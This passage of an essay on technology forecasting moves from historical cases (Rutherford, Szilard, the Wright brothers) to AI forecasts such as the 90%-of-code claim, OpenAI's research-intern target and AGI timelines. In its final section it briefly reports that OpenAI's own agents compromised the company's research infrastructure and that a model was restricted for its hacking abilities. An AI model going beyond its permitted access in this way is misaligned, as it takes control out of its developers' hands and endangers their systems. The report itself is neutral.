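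Accounts of Rutherford's exact words differ. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as ruling out atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". A 1939 biography has him add that people were "not likely ever" to control it well enough for commercial use. In the first version he claims only that nobody yet knew how to do it, which was true, but in the second he also predicts that nobody was likely to find a way. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends the remark as reasonable because Rutherford was discussing proton beams, which were hopeless as a source of power. In 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy.

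The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing a street when he thought of a way around the problem. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei and release four neutrons, and so on. The experimenter would have to supply only the first neutron. If none were lost, 80 doublings would produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, enough to split every nucleus in roughly half a kilogram of uranium. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to September 12, 1933.

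Szilard didn't know whether such an element existed. An error in the published mass of helium had misled him into suspecting beryllium. He wanted to test all 92 elements but couldn't raise the £2,000 he needed. After experiments on indium also disappointed him, he wrote to the British Admiralty on December 21, 1938, to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons split uranium.

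Szilard heard the news of fission in January 1939 and saw at once that the fragments might release more neutrons. Enrico Fermi had independently thought of this, but his first response to Szilard's concern was "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. On March 3, Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the extra neutrons and detected them in one afternoon. By July, Szilard had calculated that uranium and graphite were a promising combination, and on December 2, 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor.

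For more than five of those nine years, success depended on an open scientific question. Under a strict reading of the criteria, no one could have named a date before the summer of 1939, less than three and a half years before the reactor ran. Refusing to name a date in 1933 was therefore correct, but anyone who concluded that a reactor was many decades away was wrong.

Nuclear power, which Rutherford had in mind, took longer. The first reactor initially produced about half a watt, and the first commercial-scale nuclear power station, Britain's Calder Hall, opened in 1956, 23 years after his speech. The war also sped up the work, because governments paid for it without asking whether it would make money.

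Physicists had been forecasting atomic energy for decades by then, and Badash and colleagues found confident statements on both sides. In January 1933, after a talk by the president of MIT, a newspaper reported that science was ready to harness a "vast force". The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected success only after people had traveled to the moon. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned, the more remote the goal seemed.

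Lev Landau's forecast from 1934 was the most useful. He said that getting atomic energy with charged particles looked like science fiction, but that "one is all set" if somebody finds a reaction in which neutrons release more neutrons. Landau gave no date, but he correctly named the missing discovery. His forecast is close to the conditional kind that Diallo recommends, and a reader in January 1939 could have used it to recognize that the situation had changed.

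### Flight and Go

Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Flight was much closer to meeting the criteria in 1901 than atomic energy was in 1933. Otto Lilienthal had made many successful glides in the 1890s, and the Wrights knew that they needed enough lift, a way to steer and a light engine. Wilbur was discouraged because that summer's glider produced far less lift than he had calculated from published tables, and he mistook this engineering problem for a much deeper one. Over the next few months the brothers tested small wings in a homemade wind tunnel and got better figures.

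Only a few years earlier, a suitable engine had still been missing. According to the technology analyst Benedict Evans in *Not even wrong* (2020), the inventor Hiram Maxim wrote that he had everything about flight working except a steam engine with enough power for its weight. The internal combustion engine then solved the problem. Evans points out that Maxim had no roadmap, because he could only hope for an unknown invention at an unknown time.

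AlphaGo's victory at Go was a smaller surprise. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine might need ten years to beat a top player without a handicap. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Most of the components already existed. Programs had been improving for years by playing out large numbers of possible games, and neural networks had become good at recognizing patterns. DeepMind combined the two and trained the result with far more computing power. So Coulom's guess was about eight years too long, but there was already a path to the technology.

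Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), named two mistakes that explain much of the difference between these cases. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. Clarke's example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to have proved that flight was impossible although George Cayley, Octave Chanute and others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from known facts but doesn't allow for important ones not yet discovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never know the chemical composition of the stars. Within decades, astronomers were using the spectroscope to identify elements in stars by the light they emit or absorb. Clarke also classes Rutherford's mistake as a failure of imagination.

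Diallo's criteria protect fairly well against a failure of nerve. A forecaster who has to list the gliders, the remaining problems and the available engines is less likely to declare flight impossible. The criteria can't protect against a failure of imagination, because nobody could have listed the spectroscope in 1833 or fission in 1933. Clarke concluded that such breakthroughs can't be anticipated, but that no picture of the future is valid if it ignores them. His argument is therefore a reason to keep some probability on early arrival, but it gives no way to work out how much.

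### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky applied cases like these to AGI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued against people who thought AGI was too distant for useful safety research and wanted to wait for a clear sign that it was coming.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. A student alone reported it 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people in groups hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows the others have too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects no equivalent for AGI, because any sign short of AGI itself will be open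 to dispute.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt confident forecasts that a technology is far off. When experts say "fifty years", they often mean that they can't see how to do it, and this feels the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two. Progress also depends on the people who know the most, so everyone else will see less of the solution than they do. Fermi had changed his mind well before the reactor ran, but a physicist outside the project might still have thought it was decades away. Tools also improve, so the difficulty of today's work is a poor guide to how hard it will be in the future. In 2017 Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

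At a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where understanding a pronoun takes common sense. The best programs then scored 50 to 60%, and a paper published a few months later reported up to 70%. Language models reached about 90% in 2019, soon after the two years ended, so the second prediction seems to have held, but narrowly.

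The silence suggests that the panelists hadn't derived their confidence from a detailed model of progress. It doesn't show that they were wrong about AGI, since someone can be unsure which tasks AI will master next year and still have reasons to think that the whole of human intelligence will take much longer. Yudkowsky argues that a forecaster can't justify "fifty years" any more than "five" without knowing which pieces of AGI are missing and how hard each is to find. Diallo's criteria require the same information.

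Yudkowsky's evidence is weaker than his logic. He had lost the source for his claim that Fermi also said fifty years, and he admits that people who predicted decades were often right. One commenter in a MetaFilter discussion of the essay objected that AI has had the opposite problem, because people had been calling it ten years away since before the commenter was born. Another reader compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, which again assumes a constant arrival rate.

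Wilbur Wright's estimate might be an example. If "fifty years" means a constant 2% chance each year, the chance of arrival within two years is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. Among 100 technologies that fit that description, about four would arrive within two years, and people would still remember those four a century later.

Some of the signs that Yudkowsky discussed have since appeared. He predicted that leading researchers would believe AGI was close only when they could see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI impressed them in conversation, by which point he thought AGI would already be here. Altman has since claimed to know how to build AGI, and a later commenter asked whether ChatGPT's conversational ability meant that it was already AGI. People still disagree about how close AGI is, as Yudkowsky expected. But unless ChatGPT counts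 as AGI, he was wrong to think that AI would not converse impressively until AGI had arrived.

### The technologies that never came

Fermi and the Wrights are famous because their technologies arrived, but a forecaster needs to know what happened to all the technologies that had no known path, including the forgotten ones. Evans describes two opposite mistakes: dismissing a technology because it looks like a toy, and believing in it because people also laughed at the Wright brothers. Neither looking like a toy nor being laughed at shows whether a technology will work.

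Evans compares the Wrights' airplane with the Bell Rocket Belt, a jet pack that flew for 21 seconds. The airplane was a breakthrough in principle and there were clear ways to improve it. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years after the Wrights' first flight. The Rocket Belt used almost a liter of fuel a second, so flying for half an hour would have taken nearly two tonnes of fuel, which nobody can carry on their back. He says engineers knew this in 1962, so the comparison doesn't depend on hindsight.

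Clarke's own forecasts provide more examples. In a talk from about 1970, he suggested that a few decades of breeding could produce an animal, perhaps based on the chimpanzee, to do housework by 2001. He also thought that drugs or electronics might reduce sleep to about an hour a day. He expected ultra-intelligent machines "probably" by 2001 and a home screen with a keyboard and camera within ten years. The home screen arrived later than he predicted and depended on steady improvements in electronics that were already under way. Nobody had a path to the animal servants or the reduction in sleep, and neither has arrived.

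The famous cases can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people imagine 1,000 technologies with no known path, and 20 of them, or 2%, arrive within ten years. Another 50 technologies have a known path, and 25 of them, or 50%, arrive in the same period. A forecaster should then give a technology with no known path a 2% chance of arriving within ten years, compared with 50% for one with a path. A historian who starts from the 45 technologies that arrived would conclude that the lack of a path hardly matters, because 20 of them, or 44%, started without one.

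Nobody knows the real percentages, and they surely differ between technologies. Physicists learned in 1903 that radium gives off heat continuously, which was an existence proof for atomic energy, as the human brain is for AGI. An existence proof should make a technology somewhat more likely to arrive than one that people have only imagined.

A small probability can also be large enough to act on. When Fermi called a 10% chance of a chain reaction "remote", Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi did this by playing down the possibility, while Szilard assumed a chain reaction would work and took precautions. Szilard's choice fits the standard in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), which judges a forecast mainly by whether it leads to better decisions.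 By that standard, a forecast that gives a 10% chance and no date can be good even if the technology never arrives.

### Forecasts that people have scored

Studies that score many forecasts avoid some of the bias that comes from relying on famous cases. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 statements about the technology of 2020. They came from five sources published in the 1990s or based on work from that decade, including a think tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated how far each forecast had come true, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely).

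Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, a system anywhere in the developed world had reached readiness level 8, was on sale, or was in use in the field, even experimentally. They didn't require wide use, because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment. The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about information technology, such as sensors and communications, scored 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that hit targets in direct view scored only 0.50.

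These scores are impressive for such a long horizon, but they don't show that the forecasters could date an invention. If a technology was forecast for 2020 and arrived in 2001, the forecast would still count as correct. Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague to judge, and they didn't count technologies that arrived but that no one on their list had predicted. They call the last omission a serious limitation, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon it didn't foresee as from one that never works.

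Fye and colleagues (2013) used a much stricter test of timing. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the predicted wait, so an event forecast for ten years ahead had to happen between seven and thirteen years after the forecast. About 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more did. The 14% is far below Kott and Perconti's 0.76, partly because Kott and Perconti scored whether the predicted developments happened rather than when.

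Fye and colleagues also compared nine features of the forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. The forecast dates were about as likely to be too late as too early. This is evidence against a general rule that technologies take longer than people predict, and it suggests that the planning fallacy may apply less consistently when people forecast projects other than their own.

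Albright's 2002 review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a pattern like the one in the military study. According to Kott and Perconti, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright suggested that people in 1967 could already see steady trends in the cost and capability of electronics. If so, this is indirect evidence for Diallo's third criterion, read loosely so that a long record of progress counts as a pathway. But information technology also differs from other fields in ways unrelated to pathways. For example, software is cheap to copy and needs no new factories.

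Japan has the longest series of national technology forecasts. Roughly every five years since 1971, its government has asked thousands of experts when particular technologies will arrive. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own. In more recent surveys, experts give one date for when a technology will be technically possible and another for when it will be in use in society. This avoids much of the confusion about which event counts as arrival. The 2019 survey covered 702 topics and looked ahead to 2050.

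When the organizers checked the 1971 forecasts about twenty years later, roughly two-thirds had come true at least in part, but fewer than a third had come true completely. Counting partial successes therefore more than doubles the apparent accuracy, and the judges have to decide what "partial" means.

### The record on AI

The older AI forecasts that can be checked were mostly too optimistic. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions current in 2012 looked much like earlier ones that had already failed. This suggests that forecasters chose 15 to 25 years more from habit than from evidence about AI. We can infer little from this about forecasts made in 2026, because forecasters can now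 draw on working systems and measured trends that didn't exist in 2012.

Recent forecasts of AI's performance on specific tests, by contrast, have tended to underestimate progress. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median estimate was 8.6% among AI experts and 2.3% among superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025. The institute reported in 2026, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

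These two records are consistent, because the early forecasters were predicting the full range of human intelligence, while the tournament question covered one exam with clear answers. Forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI too soon. But the recent errors are a good reason not to treat "I can't see how AI would do this" as a probability near zero.

### The test nobody has run

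None of these researchers recorded whether each technology had a proof of concept, identified barriers, a known pathway and a prospect of economic viability when the forecast was made. No published study seems to have scored forecasts this way. When a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if a certain line of research succeeded, Kott and Perconti changed the statement to say that it would be available. This made scoring easier, but it removed the condition, which was often the best record of what the forecaster thought still had to happen.

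A proper test would use every forecast from a fixed source, such as all the topics in one of the Japanese surveys, so that nobody could pick memorable successes. Each forecast would need a precise arrival event and a date. For vague older forecasts, researchers would have to specify both before looking up the outcomes. They would also need a separate list of important technologies that arrived in the same period, to count how many nobody had predicted and how many of those had lacked a path.

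Raters would then judge the four criteria using only documents from the time of the forecast. This is the hardest part, because anyone who knows that airplanes fly will find the path in 1901 easier to see. Choosing obscure technologies and removing their names would help. At least two raters should judge each case independently, since Diallo's terms are loose enough for reasonable people to disagree. Rating today's technologies and waiting would be the cleanest solution, but the results would take decades.

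Technologies that haven't arrived yet also have to stay in the data. If a forecast from 2010 still hasn't come true in 2026, researchers know only that the wait is more than 16 years. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They handle it with survival analysis, a set of methods that counts the years without an event instead of discarding the case. Dropping the technologies that haven't arrived would make those without a path seem to arrive much sooner than they do.

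The study would need a large sample. Suppose that 40% of technologies that meet the criteria arrive within ten years, compared with 20% of those that don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

technologies. That is feasible. But distinguishing a 2% chance of early arrival from a 5% chance would take nearly 600 in each group, and separating the effects of four criteria that often occur together would take more again.

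The results should include the spread of arrival dates as well as the average. If technologies that fail the criteria arrive at widely scattered times, with a fair number arriving early, forecasters should refuse to give a date for such a technology but shouldn't call it distant. If almost none arrive within twenty years, forecasters would also be justified in calling it "far off".

Several of the older Japanese surveys already contain part of what a rater would need, because they asked experts which obstacles, such as technical problems, cost and regulation, each topic faced. Someone could also go back to Kott and Perconti's five sources, restore the conditions to the 81 statements, and check whether the forecasts that named obstacles were more accurate than the rest.

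## Three AI forecasts judged by the criteria

Readers can apply the criteria to a single forecast even without such a study. Three useful cases are a forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code, OpenAI's dates for automating its own research, and the competing forecasts of AGI.

### Ninety percent of the code

When asked on March 10, 2025, how AI would affect jobs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected it to be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months (transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said more cautiously that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

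The deadline was therefore September 10, 2025, but the arrival event was unclear. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, or whether code in a script that someone runs once and deletes should count as much as code in a finished product.

The forecast met the four criteria fairly well. AI was already generating 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, which served as a proof of concept. The barriers Amodei named concerned specification and design, which people could handle while AI wrote 90% of the lines. His pathway was the loose kind, a trend of models improving as companies trained them with more computation and data. Google's heavy use of AI suggested that the tools were worth their cost.

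But the criteria don't supply a value for N, and six months is very little time for companies to change how they work. Even at Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code until February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write and edit code directly.

In September 2025 Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. Soon afterward he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said he meant many teams, but "not uniformly".

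Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes his first answer. Redwood, an AI safety organization, estimated Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code, the code that engineers accept into a shared codebase, at about 50% in October 2025. It based the estimate on public statements and private conversations.

Later figures came mostly from the companies themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, reported that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, which engineers then approved. For most other businesses, Fortune (2026) gave a range of 20% to 40%. The verdict depends on which of these counts:

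| Code that counts | AI's share | Was it 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Code at most businesses | 20% to 40% in January 2026 | No |
| New code at Google | 50% in fall 2025, 75% in April 2026 | No |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025 (Redwood's estimate), over 80% in May 2026 | Almost certainly not |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025 (Redwood's estimate) | Possibly |
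| Code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% in October 2025 (Redwood's estimate) | Probably |

Most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean code in general, and on that reading the forecast failed badly. For merged code at Anthropic, it was right about the direction but too early. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic still claimed only "more than 80%", although the true share may have been higher because its count misses some of Claude's lines. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) shows how easily such numbers can mislead. In January 2026, the head of Claude Code said AI wrote all of his own code, while a company spokesperson gave 70% to 90% for Anthropic as a whole.

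A 90% share also means less for jobs than it seems to. If engineers still wrote as many lines themselves, a 90% share would imply ten times as much code in total. Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One reader objected that merged code has to pass review, and expected at least a fourfold gain. Anthropic later reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, which the company also thought was somewhat too high.

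In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That margin of error would be excellent for a ten-year forecast, but it is far too wide to support a forecast of three to six months.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced its dates in a livestream on October 28, 2025. Sam Altman wrote the next day that the company had "internal goals" of an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that run AI models), and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal" (Kellogg, *Bluesky Thread*, 2025). These are targets rather than forecasts, although Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman calling the first "plausible".

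His post didn't define either system or list the remaining barriers. In the same thread, a developer described using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to manage 16 experiments at once, which was already something close to a proof of concept for the intern. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition leaves out the hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

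OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition included longer tasks of a few days. High-level planning also made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

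The claim is still plausible, because "under human direction" allows people to intervene, and human interns need help too. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. But OpenAI wrote the definition, made the measurements and announced the result, so the evidence is weaker than an outside test would provide.

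### Two rejected papers

The closest thing to an outside test is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, along with $3,000 to spend on the model, GPU time and access to the web. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

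The agents did the engineering almost entirely on their own. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug. Of the eleven project collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, and the authors rejected both. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer working for the agents never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both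 agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. These biases probably don't explain such low scores, but they would matter more if a future paper came close to acceptance.

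The experiment is consistent with OpenAI's claim about its intern, and the agents' engineering supports the claim. But an independent researcher has to choose what to test and recognize when an approach has failed, tasks an intern can leave to a supervisor.

### An automated researcher by March 2028

The second target was still about 18 months away when OpenAI announced the intern, and its arrival event is even less clear. Asked about AGI in the livestream, Altman said the goal for March 2028 was to have a true automated AI researcher "and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A company that can choose the definition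 after seeing the result will find it easier to meet the date. The most useful definition for applying the criteria is a system that can take an open research question and produce work that experts accept.

Such a system has only a partial proof of concept. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on how a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong one could do if it trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of it in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which had no score to improve, the agents failed.

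An AI-written paper has also passed peer review. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because papers are easy to generate and a developer can submit many and report only the successes. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

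The main barrier is research judgment, but nobody knows whether that is an engineering problem. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and model designs can produce it. The company's own evidence is mixed, with models getting better at avoiding bad decisions but not yet matching good ones. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful turn and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model rated the AI's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. When the researcher's choice had been good, however, the AI's suggestion was rated better only about 20% of the time.

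OpenAI hasn't published a known pathway in the strict sense, but the reviews of the two rejected papers suggest one. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. If AI can judge research reliably, developers could use its verdicts to train models that do better research. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers can recognize good research or reject everything.

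Economic viability looks like the easiest criterion to meet. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that is about $150,000, which is probably less than such a researcher earns. Those in the top tenth used more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. OpenAI evidently thinks this is worth the money. But experiments also need computing power, and adding more agents won't make that cheaper.

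The target therefore does well on viability, partly meets the first two criteria, and meets the third only if a trend counts as a pathway. This makes March 2028 possible, but there isn't enough evidence to call it likely.

### Why the AGI dates are so far apart

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, gave the best-known estimate of a decade. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that he was reacting to "over-prediction" in the industry, where people were talking about the year of agents. He meant an agent that could work like an employee or intern. He argued that no such agent existed yet because AI wasn't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, was poor at using computers and couldn't keep learning on the job.

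This is close to the kind of forecast Diallo recommends, because Karpathy said what was missing and considered the problems "tractable" but difficult. Listeners can check that list over time. For instance, the agents in the NeurIPS experiment used a web browser to submit drafts for review and collected the replies from an email account, so part of the computer-use problem is already solved.

Karpathy gave less support for the number itself. When Patel asked why it should take a decade rather than one year or fifty, Karpathy cited an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he said. He also described a barrier that had been missing from an earlier list. At OpenAI he had worked on agents that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The project failed because such agents needed to be built on top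 of a language model, which didn't yet exist.

Other forecasters mean different things by arrival:

| Forecaster | Arrival event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI can do anything a person can do on a computer, as well as a Nobel Prize winner in many fields | Two to four years, with 70% to 80% confidence |
| Lifland of the AI Futures Project, May 2025 | AI can do any coding task that a company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply | Median of 2030 |
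| Redwood Research, October 2025 | AI fully automates research engineering at the leading AI company | Median around the start of 2032 |
| Karpathy | An agent can do the work of an employee or intern | About a decade |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

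The condition in the last row makes the forecast look earlier than it is. The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median of 2050 applies only if that happens, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Combining the panel's two medians is only approximate, but the unconditional median must be later than 2050.

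The word "every" probably matters even more. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and that after AI masters coding, the wait for each is exponentially distributed with a mean of five years. Half of the occupations would fall within about three and a half years. If the waits are independent, the last one takes, on average,

5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 26 years.

Two people who agree on the date for every occupation could therefore give overall dates more than 20 years apart, because one is waiting for half of the occupations and the other for all. That gap is as large as the one between Lifland's 2030 and the institute's 2050. In reality their dates would be closer, because the same improvements in AI help with many occupations at once. The effect also appears in real forecasts, since the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave dates 69 years apart for two descriptions of full human-level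 ability.

We can't tell exactly how much of the spread in the table comes from definitions, because different people answered each question, but definitions can't explain all of it. Amodei's event is more demanding than Karpathy's, since a Nobel Prize winner can do more than an intern, yet he expects it several years sooner. So the two men disagree about how quickly the missing abilities will come. To narrow the disagreement, forecasters would have to give dates for the same list of events, such as an agent that keeps learning on the job or one that writes a paper experts accept.

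Karpathy named the barriers but gave no probabilities. The institute's panel gave probabilities for a well-defined event, but its median doesn't show which barriers the experts had in mind.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Diallo's criteria treat the remaining work as separate from the technology. But current AI systems already help with AI development, so barriers that would take people ten years to overcome on their own might take less time.

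How much less depends on the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If coding and running experiments take up 60% of research time and AI makes them ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if those tasks took no time, the factor would be only 2.5. At 2.2 times the 2024 pace, the gaps that Lifland estimated at about 43 months would take about 20 months.

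Anthropic has already noticed the limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for code and experiments suggest, and says computing power may be another bottleneck.

The main uncertainty is the size of p. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that big new ideas arrive years apart. If such routine work makes up 90% of research instead of 60%, the same tenfold gain makes research as a whole 5.3 times faster. But Kirgis and colleagues write that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. If the remaining barriers require original ideas, faster experiments may help only a little.

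A forecaster should state whether N assumes today's pace of research or an accelerating one. Two forecasters who agree about how much work is left may still give estimates of ten years and four years because they assume different paces.

### When developers choose to stop

People can also delay a technology on purpose. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training because it had discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities.

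The August restrictions show why a pause may delay a date less than expected. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analyzed. But researchers gave more computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

A longer or wider pause would matter more. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki had called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and wanted mandatory safety rules. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It said this would be hard to arrange because several companies in several countries would have to agree, and because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

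Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave deliberate delay its own probability in their forecast, and the same approach works for a single date. Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI a 50% chance of an automated researcher by March 2028 if nobody pauses, and a 30% chance of a pause long enough to miss the date. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Stating both numbers helps readers see later whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or the chance of a pause.
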